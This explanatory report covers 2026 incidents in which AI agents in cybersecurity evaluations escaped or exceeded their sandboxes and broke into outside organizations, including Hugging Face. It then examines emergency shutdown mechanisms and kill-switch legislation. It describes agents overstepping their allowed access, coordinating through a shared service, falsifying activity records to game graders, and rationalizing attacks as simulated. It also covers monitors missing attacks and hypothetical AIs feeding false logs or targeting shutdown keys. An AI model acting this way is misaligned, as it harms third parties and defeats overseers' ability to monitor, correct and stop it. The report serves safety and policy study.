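OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, describes an environment in which each run had its own container, with a command line, programming tools and sometimes a browser. Separate controls limited what the container could reach on the network, more strictly for some tasks than for others. Many agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let the containers fetch them from an internal service that could itself reach the internet. Some tasks could also use a central cache of web pages. The containers therefore never had to contact public sites directly. OpenAI says these rules balanced security and usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time.

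OpenAI intended agents on different tasks to work separately, but they all used the same package service, and many shared one set of credentials for it. The company had switched off the filters that normally block hacking for the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors that read models' written reasoning weren't running on these evaluations either.

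In 2016, Babcock and colleagues called for containers that keep simultaneous experiments from communicating and stop one test from leaving data for the next. A service that every agent could read from and write to met neither requirement. The agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service.

### Warnings from May to July

The first attempts came during ordinary training. On May 8, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried and failed to reach them through the package service. On May 12, another agent left a note in the service asking whether anyone had a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By May 26, agents had used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of the messages and forbidden connections around that time, but OpenAI says the leaders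 responsible for incident response still did not grasp the board's significance in early July.

On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a security monitor flagged scanning inside the research network. Investigators traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and linked it to agents using the package service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The alarm may have looked routine because hacking is expected in a hacking test.

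The agents' traffic knocked out the service on July 4. While restoring it, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt it, removed the shared credentials from new runs and blocked the routes they knew about. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. OpenAI kept the design in which many agents shared one connected service, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

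### From the internet to Hugging Face

Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8. The earliest runs examined in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) had started about three hours before. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on a new message board, where the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model running without its usual filters.

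The message board made the container much easier to escape because it preserved the progress of every agent that posted there. One agent passed its notes to a successor that had the same task and a larger computing budget. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

About 700 agents took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face, which began early on July 11. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and copied four private code repositories. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI (2026) added in a July 28 update to its first public statement that the models had also used four accounts on four other services.

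Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents wanted to know how the test was scored, though OpenAI had at first believed that they were after the test's solutions. The agents had already worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed that a grader would read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's grader did not do this, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first evening, and breaking into another company did not raise their scores.

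The attack ended without OpenAI deciding to stop it. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

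### How long it took to notice and to stop

The times below follow from the record of events in OpenAI's technical report.

| Event | Date | Since agents reached the internet | Since the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| First data taken from Hugging Face's servers | July 11 | 3 days 5 hours | |
| Security alert at OpenAI | July 19 | 11 days 12 hours | |
| Staff begin stopping the runs | July 19 | 11 days 18 hours | 5 hours 34 minutes |
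| New ExploitGym runs fully blocked | July 20 | about 12 days | about 1 day |
| Research model's workloads reported shut down and weights locked | July 23 | about 15 days | about 4 days |
| Training and use of the model and its derivatives halted | July 25 | about 17 days | about 6 days |
| One more checkpoint found and shut down | July 29 | about 21 days | about 10 days |

About two-thirds of the 17 days between the escape and the full halt passed before the alert on July 19. Even a perfect off switch, pressed as soon as the alert came, would have been six days too late to protect Hugging Face. Someone would have had to notice and act within three days of the escape. The first known internet access was on May 26, almost eight weeks before the alert.

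The alert on July 19 came from an attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company found the link to Hugging Face only the next day. In the five and a half hours before staff began stopping the runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and even a few hours' delay can be too long if an intruder might use that time to attack the monitoring.

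On June 27, the alarm worked, and the people who investigated it correctly identified the source. They then decided not to use the off switch. Stopping the run that day might not have prevented the later attack, since OpenAI could have restarted the tests without fixing the flaws. But the alarm came two weeks before the first data left Hugging Face, and it was the best opportunity to look into what the agents were doing.

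The checkpoint found on July 29 points to a simpler problem, which is that a developer can't switch off copies it has lost track of. OpenAI had reported the research model's family shut down six days earlier, but this checkpoint from the same family had little traffic, so it was missed.

Stopping the agents did not undo what they had done. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model had found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. Shutting down agents therefore has to include removing the accounts, keys and storage they leave behind, because another system may use them.

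OpenAI says that the reasoning monitors it had in place by late August would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. However, the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the monitors would detect an unfamiliar attack.

### Anthropic's connected sandboxes

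Anthropic began reviewing its own records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it examined 141,006 runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems. The earliest was in April.

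All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, a format much like ExploitGym's, in an environment built by the testing company Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Claude therefore had no barrier to break through, and a correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* notes that, by Anthropic's account, the models did not "escape".

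The three models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs it recognized that the systems were real, and it carried on each time. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, where 15 real systems installed it. It then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It had noted early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but talked itself into believing that everything was simulated.
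- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review and had identified the three incidents by the second. Incidents in runs from April had gone unnoticed for about three months. Neither of the two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had detected the intrusion, but the software repository's automatic security checks removed the malicious package within about an hour.

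According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), before the incidents the company generally reviewed only a sample of such records, and only after the fact. Six bad runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random sample of a tenth of the runs would have had a 53 percent chance of missing all six, so spot checks are a poor way to find rare failures, even serious ones.

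The first review was incomplete too. In August, Anthropic found records that its search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic wrote in its later assessment that this model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The company then scanned about 481 million records, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other cases as severe as these four.

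### Where the safeguards failed

The barrier around OpenAI's test environment had an unknown flaw, while Anthropic's environment had an open connection that each company thought was closed. Even thorough checks can miss an unknown flaw, but anyone can find an open connection by trying it before the test starts. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment.

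OpenAI had more layers, but they depended on one another. The package service connected agents that should have been separate, held credentials that many of them shared, and had the internet access that the containers lacked, so a flaw in that service weakened several barriers at once. OpenAI's staff also misjudged an alarm, while Anthropic's staff got none because the company wasn't watching most of these runs as they happened.

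On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions online during a cybersecurity test. No barrier had failed, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test. Testers who allow such access depend on the model's restraint and on someone watching what it does.

None of these environments had an air gap, so the incidents don't show whether one would have held. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* argues that computer security will take years to become strong enough for robust containment, while AI abilities advance much faster. OpenAI's case supports this, because agents found new flaws within a day or two of a repair. Anthropic's case supports it less, because a routine check would have been enough to prevent the escape.

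### Evaluator error or misalignment

OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests were both badly set up, and the models may have done what such tests encourage. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22 percent) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger computing budgets were more likely to join the board. Anthropic told its models something false about their surroundings and never told them which systems were off limits.

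Broken tasks explain why the agents began looking for a way around the test, but not why so many continued after recognizing that they were exceeding their instructions. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one approved way of attacking its target, and that agents often wrote that the Hugging Face attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. A few refused, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this manipulation. In all the records, the reviewers found at most six cases of an agent considering telling a human, and no agent did so.

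At least 96 agents also falsified parts of their own activity records. The examples the reviewers found were small trials aimed at the automatic grader, not people. Even so, this is the kind of tampering that Babcock and colleagues wanted containers to prevent.

Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI for their review, and the company could remove non-public information from their text. There was so much material that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of it. Their evidence on how the agents behaved is strong, but they agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the review can't establish how well the company did.

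In July, Anthropic called its own cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In the later assessment, Anthropic says it shouldn't have made such strong claims on that basis. It now describes two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which models read the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. It had seen milder recklessness before, for instance when Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials.

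Experiments on Mythos 5 led to much of this change. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model the individual results from its run, the copies judged 79 percent of them to be signs of a real system. The model had clearly made that judgment about 1 percent of the time during the run itself. Adding stronger evidence that the internet was real changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on its actions. It gave up its plan only when it received an explicit message that the target was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

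The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had first presented as grounds for cautious optimism, may have been luck. When researchers restarted the model from points in the same run, it usually continued the attack. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models' rate is lower, but still far too high to rely on them without containment.

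The two readings also overlap, because badly made training tasks can produce the misalignment. OpenAI found that training had rewarded its research model for getting around obstacles in forbidden ways, and that this probing became more common during one training run. Anthropic tested the idea by training a model on 80 flawed tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's released models, misbehaved less.

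Which reading is right matters little for containment, because a model's alignment mainly affects how often it attacks the container. OpenAI reports that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold cut would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, and one agent that finds a hole can tell the others.

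### What the companies changed

OpenAI's plan assumes that an attacker may compromise any single program, service or machine. Risky code written by models must now run inside virtual machines. Two separate network barriers, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster of computers, restrict what the code can reach. This is an attempt to make the layers of defense independent of each other, which they were not in the July environment. The plan bans high-risk work from reaching the internet even indirectly, except through a cache for specific needs, and calls for isolating, restricting or replacing shared services. OpenAI also wants its own models to attack these defenses regularly, so that it finds new gaps first.

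On June 27, the run continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. Under the new response rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor raising an alert. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rules also specify in advance who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

By late August, only part of this was in place. OpenAI already required reasoning monitors for all training and evaluation in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It was still moving work into the stronger sandboxes and building a tool to halt every evaluation of a given type at once. Some research was slowly resuming, but the largest planned training run remained on hold, which delayed considerable work. OpenAI aimed to make shutdown fully automatic later. The offline training environment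 followed in October, and by November OpenAI described automatically halting any model that its monitors detect on the internet.

In the separate OpenAI case that Stan reported, an agent ran for two and a half hours after getting online, more than twice the one hour that the new targets allow between a flag and a pause.

Anthropic built a program that watches for attempts to probe or leave a test environment. It blocks these actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards must now keep their sandboxes offline by default and verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to break out under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved. Prompts must state limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts that may turn out to be false.

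Reminding a model which systems are off limits helps, but the effect fades. When researchers reminded Mythos 5, it stopped at once in 90 percent of trials. When it had taken three more steps since the reminder, it stopped in only 40 percent.

When tested on records of the incidents, Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the dangerous behavior. A different set of monitors, which review a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to class the attack as harmless.

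## Legal and physical obstacles to an emergency shutdown

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could stop their own agents because they controlled access to the models. A government would find it harder to stop an AI whose developer would not or could not do so. Officials would need to find the computers running it, get their owners to act, and have the legal power to insist. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that American officials could not currently cut the power to a runaway AI both quickly and lawfully.

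### Who holds the switches

An AI has no single equivalent of the emergency systems that halt a process at a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a series of "intervention levels", from the chips and buildings an AI needs to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has one or more owners with the technical ability to interrupt it, and these may not include the AI's developer. For example, a cloud company may own the chips and a telephone company may own the cable leading out of the building.

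Operators at each level can also choose between narrow and broad measures. A network operator can block one internet address or cut the connections between many. A data center operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Suppose a dangerous agent is using 8 of the 50,000 chips in a data center. Disconnecting those 8 stops only the agent, while disconnecting the building also stops the work on the other 49,992, some of which might be serving a hospital or a bank. But to disconnect only the agent's chips, the operator must first identify them, which may be hard because, as Scribner notes, the most capable systems run across many computers.

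The right switch depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can close the account or block the address. If an agent has left its container without the company's knowledge, stopping it may require several broader measures at once, carried out by switch owners who have never worked together. Feldgoise and colleagues list what officials would need to know before giving an order: where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that switch and how to reach them, and how to check that the measure worked.

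In July, OpenAI was slow to notice that its own agents had escaped, even though it had the logs, and an outside authority would start with less information. It is also difficult to check that a shutdown has worked. OpenAI overlooked a checkpoint that was still running.

### The escalation ladder

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six steps. The measures become less precise and more costly toward the end, so officials would normally try them in order.

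| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | The developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection and canceling of credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The agent holds accounts or keys that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
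| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | The data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data center operator | Many private companies must act, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI is using computers abroad |

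In July, OpenAI had trouble with the first two rungs, monitoring and credentials, but it eventually managed to shut down the models because the weights had stayed on its own machines. None of the 2026 escapes required the last three rungs, so the evidence about those comes from law, engineering and ordinary power failures.

According to Colgan and colleagues, officials would need to consider cutting the power if the developer refused to act for commercial or legal reasons, if it had no means of stopping the system, if the AI had turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or if nobody could agree in time that control had been lost. A capable AI could bring about all four by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, or by feeding them false monitoring data so that they never see a problem. Multiplying the four probabilities would therefore underestimate the chance of them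 happening together, for the same reason that multiplying the failure rates of a container's layers can be misleading.

An order compelling carriers to disconnect a data center fails if even one connection stays open, whereas a nested container holds as long as one layer is sound. If a data center has five outside connections, and each carrier independently has a 90 percent chance of cutting its own in time, the chance of isolating the building is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

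### A runaway agent in a rented data center

The Brown report sets aside the most extreme emergencies, in which officials might ignore legal obstacles. Its example is a moderately dangerous agent running on hardware that investigators can identify.

A developer licenses a frontier model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial hacking work. The firm runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a colocation data center, which houses many companies' computers. The license restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or the machines running it, so the developer cannot shut the agent down.

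Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of the credentials to cancel. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the people trying to keep it out. Throughout, it gives the firm false logs that show nothing wrong.

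The firm could still stop the agent if somebody convinced it that its logs were false. If it refused, or took a week to investigate, the authorities would have to turn to the data center operator. The operator can cut off a tenant, but it might hesitate to do so on the word of an official with no clear legal authority, since the tenant could sue. Colgan and colleagues therefore think the courts are the realistic way to force a shutdown if private companies don't act voluntarily. Going to court could be too slow for an agent that is still spreading through hospital networks.

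The report identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail. They include difficulty finding where the agent is running, backup power at the site, and several uncertainties about the law and about which institutions would carry out the order. Location is a smaller problem for an AI in development, because a frontier training run occupies thousands of chips in buildings that are hard to hide. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so if the weights leave the site, copies could run in smaller, more numerous and less visible places.

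### Cutting the power

Data center engineers work hard to keep the computers running during a power cut. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent disturbances near Washington, D.C., in which on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection.

In July 2024, a device that protects power lines from lightning failed in Northern Virginia, and 60 data centers using 1,500 megawatts dropped off the grid at once, according to da Costa's *What Happens To The Power Grid*. Microgrid Knowledge's *AI Demand Swings Could Jeopardize Both Co-located Energy Facilities and the Grid* explains that a safety mechanism in their transfer switches had moved them to their own generators. *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*, by the design firm ZURB, reports that in another disturbance, a power line went down outside Washington and data centers drawing 3,100 megawatts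 switched to backup within about 30 seconds.

The same automatic switch would defeat an emergency order to the utility to cut the power. If a site had enough diesel for 48 hours, the AI could keep running for two days after losing grid power. That would be long enough to send ten copies of a two-terabyte model elsewhere over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The authorities would have to cut the network as well, or send someone into the building to turn off the generators. They would need the operator's cooperation or a court order to do that, which puts them back on the fourth rung.

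A sudden disconnection can also harm other people. In the 2024 event, grid operators had to cut power generation quickly to prevent voltage surges. An analyst at the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie told Microgrid Knowledge that losing large users so fast can destabilize the grid and even cause a blackout. A utility ordered to disconnect several big data centers at once would have good reason to do it gradually.

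Grid operators' plans for cutting off data centers during power shortages would not help much either. ZURB reports that such cuts usually come with 30 minutes to a few days of warning, and that data center operators switch to diesel generators. This reduces demand on the grid, which is the aim in a shortage, but it leaves the computers running.

Some future sites will barely depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, whose main power supply would be on site. Several of these projects are in difficulty. In July, for example, New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for a 2.5-gigawatt campus that is part of Oracle and OpenAI's Stargate program. At a site like that, the gas supplier would be the company able to cut the power from outside, and an emergency plan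 that listed only electric utilities would omit it.

### Chips that need permission to run

An ordinary off switch works only if an order to stop reaches the machine. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall reports that Mark Nitzberg, executive director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggested making every chip in a data center stop unless it receives a message from the authorities each minute. Guillotine uses the same principle inside a single installation.

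In theory, keep-alive chips, which stop working unless they keep receiving permission to run, would avoid the worst problem in an emergency shutdown, because officials would not have to know where a chip was to stop it. An AI that disconnected itself to escape orders would also lose that permission, and backup generators would not keep the chips running without it.

The idea is still a proposal, and Nitzberg describes kill switches for AI as more "an aspiration than a reality". An earlier version, from 2024, used a license on the chip instead of a message every minute. According to the text quoted by Slashdot, the license would be a digitally signed certificate that the manufacturer administered and a regulator renewed periodically. If it expired, the chip would stop or slow down. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* adds that the certificate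 could sit on a separate processor, and that a chip might disable itself if somebody tampered with it. A requirement for new chips would not affect the many already in use, unless manufacturers could add the feature to them.

If chips need a regular signal to keep running, even a very reliable signal could cause frequent interruptions. Suppose each chip is sent a message every minute, and each message has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting lost. In a training run on 10,000 chips, some chip would miss its message about once every ten minutes, and losing one chip can hold up the whole run. If a chip stopped only after missing three messages in a row, this would happen about once in 190,000 years if the losses were independent, but a failure at the office that sends the messages would affect every chip at once. A longer grace period would protect against such failures, but it would also give a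 dangerous AI more time. With a license that lasted a month, an AI could run for up to a month after the regulator decided to stop it.

Sabotage could cause a shutdown or prevent one. Blocking the messages could shut down data centers across a country, and the 2024 proposal itself warned that criminals might exploit a badly made switch. Someone who stole the signing key could keep chips running that the authorities had tried to stop, so an AI trying to avoid shutdown would have a strong reason to go after that key.

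The sender could also abuse the power to punish a company or put pressure on another country. Foreign buyers would have a reason to prefer chips without the feature, and if enough of them did, a rogue system would have more places to run. A government could reduce the risk of abuse by dividing the key among several institutions, much as Guillotine does with its administrators. The 2024 proposals included a related capability gate built into hardware, which would require several parties to approve a risky training task before it went ahead.

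### Stopping a system that has spread

Suppose an AI and each of its copies can copy the weights to a new site every four and a half hours. After 24 hours there could be 32 copies, including the original. This assumption favors the AI, because each site would need enough suitable chips and either somebody to pay for them or a way for the AI to use them unnoticed. But at that rate, an authority that needs a day to find and close each site would fall behind. Colgan and colleagues accept that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

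Vermeer, the RAND scientist who argued alongside Heitzenrater that physical limits can restrain an AI, is much less hopeful once one has spread around the world. He finds that disrupting the internet could hinder a rogue AI's spread and coordination, but would also severely disrupt essential services. It probably wouldn't work completely either, because the internet is global and has many alternative routes. A more targeted option is "hunter/killer" AI, agents that track down and disrupt the rogue one. Vermeer calls this speculative and warns that people might lose control of the hunters too. He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable answer.

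He sees little technical difficulty in shutting systems down on a small scale. He told Hall that local shutdowns could be enough for the incidents so far, and that a local switch can be as simple as unplugging a cable. The contrast between his views of small and large shutdowns is a strong argument for acting while a system is still in one place, and for protecting its weights.

Agents that rely on a model hosted by the developer are an intermediate case. The program that carries out an agent's commands can move to another computer in seconds, but the developer can stop all such agents at once, without knowing where they are, by refusing their requests to the model. The developer loses this ability if it licenses the model to others, as in the Brown example, or publishes the weights.

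### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already made a company withdraw frontier models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the concern was the models' advanced hacking ability. The department relied on export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners.

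Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so the order in effect caused a worldwide shutdown. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) described it that way four days after the order. Americans lost access too, although the order was not aimed at them. In CSET's terms, the government ordered a fairly narrow measure and got a broad one because the company could not carry out the narrow one. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) was already calling the suspension temporary on July 23, so it lasted less than six weeks.

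The order shows that an agency can take a model away from its customers within days, even without a law written for AI. It shows much less about stopping a system that has escaped, because Anthropic obeyed, the company controlled the weights and the access to them, and the models did not resist. An order about foreign nationals also would not prevent a developer's American staff from running a model inside the company, and internal use is the main danger for an AI in development. The government got a cooperative company to carry out only part of the ladder's third rung, because the models stopped answering customers but did not have to stop running altogether.

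In a *Lawfare* article summarized by Small Wars Journal, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein objects that the episode exposed an enormous government power over frontier AI, with no coherent legal framework for when to use it or what standard to apply. Export control law governs who receives a technology. It was never written to establish how dangerous a model must be before a government may switch it off, or what evidence of safety should be enough to switch it back on.

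### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal for such rules is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, end all access to it, or suspend particular users. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could also order a company to take such steps.

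The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The company must offer the technology to others and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The secretary could give an order after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The AI sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
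- The AI did something its developer or operator had not intended, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The AI hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The AI pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The response must be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and activity records, notify users where possible, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other means. The confirmation and verification requirements address CSET's question about how to check a shutdown, and the preserved weights and records would give investigators the evidence they need.

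A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider the order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. The government could therefore act before any judge reviewed the case. That suits an emergency, but a mistaken order could keep a product offline for a week before the company got an answer even from the secretary.

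The fine for defying a shutdown order is up to $20 million a day. A company with the bill's minimum of $500 million in annual AI revenue makes about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so defying the order could cost it nearly 15 times as much as shutting down. Above about $7.3 billion a year, a day of shutdown costs more in lost sales than the maximum fine. The attorney general could also sue, and a court order would put more pressure on a large company than the fine.

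The bill fits AI in development much less well. None of the four kinds of incident includes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test. Government lawyers might argue that an attack on another company falls outside any test, or that the environment was no longer controlled, but OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on their exercise. In addition, most of the attacking agents were copies of an unreleased model that had no customers and no revenue. Whether the bill covers that model depends on whether "such technology" means the specific model or the company's AI in general.

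The sponsors say the bill addresses the problems shown by the OpenAI escape and the June suspension. The bill fits the June case poorly too, because it requires an incident to have occurred first, whereas the government acted on what the models could do. It is better suited to the future cases Lieu's office mentions, in which a deployed model goes rogue.

The bill would also be hard to apply to the Brown report's example, because the mid-sized firm running the agent would probably fall below the revenue threshold and the developer would have no control over the agent. The department could try to close this gap by requiring developers to keep a switch in every copy they license. Models with weights that anyone can download are harder still, because an order to the original developer doesn't affect copies on other people's machines. In an August interview carried by Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026),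 Lieu argued for passing the bill this year because of closed-weight models, which he said were already hacking other companies.

### Objections and rival proposals

The Lieu–Moran bill answers Frazier's questions in *Lawfare* about who would use a kill switch, on what and when, but some of the answers are very broad. Only one of its four triggers requires serious harm. An agent that hid a single minor action from a monitor would meet another trigger, and one that cheated on a task in a way its developer had not intended might too. To deal with this breadth, the sponsors rely on the requirement that the response be proportionate. A company might have to slow a model down, disable one ability or return to an earlier version long before it had to shut anything down. This is a reasonable safeguard, but the secretary would decide what was proportionate, and a court would probably review the decision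 only after it had taken effect.

The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) raises another objection, that the switch would itself be dangerous. The danger depends heavily on the design. A signal that could stop every AI chip in the country would be an obvious target for attackers. The Lieu–Moran bill leaves each company with its own switch, so an attacker would have to break into the companies one at a time. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that supports the bill, said brakes "are the reason cars go fast" in reply to the concern that a switch would hinder innovation.

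Supporters also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters favored a guaranteed ability to shut such systems down. But it is easy to agree that an off switch should exist, and a poll like that is little help in deciding who should be allowed to use it.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, took a different approach in his AI Emergency Button Act, probably the bill numbered S. 5417. It would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but the company, not the federal government, would decide when to use it. This avoids government abuse of the switch but does nothing about a developer that refuses to use it. If the requirement applies only to models that are sold, it might not cover a system still in training.

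On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he worried an open-ended rule would cover search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyze prescriptions. The House bill's cost threshold partly addresses this objection because it excludes most ordinary software, but a medical service built on a frontier model would still stop if the model were shut down. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

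Representative Tom Kean of New Jersey has also introduced kill-switch legislation. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on September 18 to speed up independent oversight and "advance the creation" of a kill switch. Creating a switch doesn't by itself give officials the power to use it, and Feldgoise and colleagues note that only some of the current proposals would grant that power.

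More basically, Colgan and colleagues criticize current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. The criticism is only partly fair to the House bill, which requires companies to build the means of shutting down their own models and provides for checks that they have used it. But the bill's emergency orders go only to the AI companies it covers. Data center operators, internet carriers and utilities that merely served those companies would have no duties under it, so the bill would leave the last three rungs of the ladder almost unchanged.

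Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that deciding in advance how the company will respond matters most. He thinks of a kill switch as a set of measures that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and expects them to fail without policies behind them. OpenAI's experience on June 27 supports his view, since its staff had the technical means to stop the run but decided they did not need to.

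None of the federal proposals has become law. In mid-September, the House bill was still in committee, and *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators said none of the Senate's AI bills was moving. In an emergency, federal officials would have to ask the company to stop, go to court, or stretch a law written for another purpose, as they did in June.

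## Verifying control before adding capability: company policies and their record

A capability gate requires a developer to show that it can control its present system before it makes a more capable one. An emergency shutdown comes later, when somebody has already built a system and can no longer manage it. The leading AI companies have written their own rules for capability gates since 2023, and they mostly judge for themselves whether they have met them.

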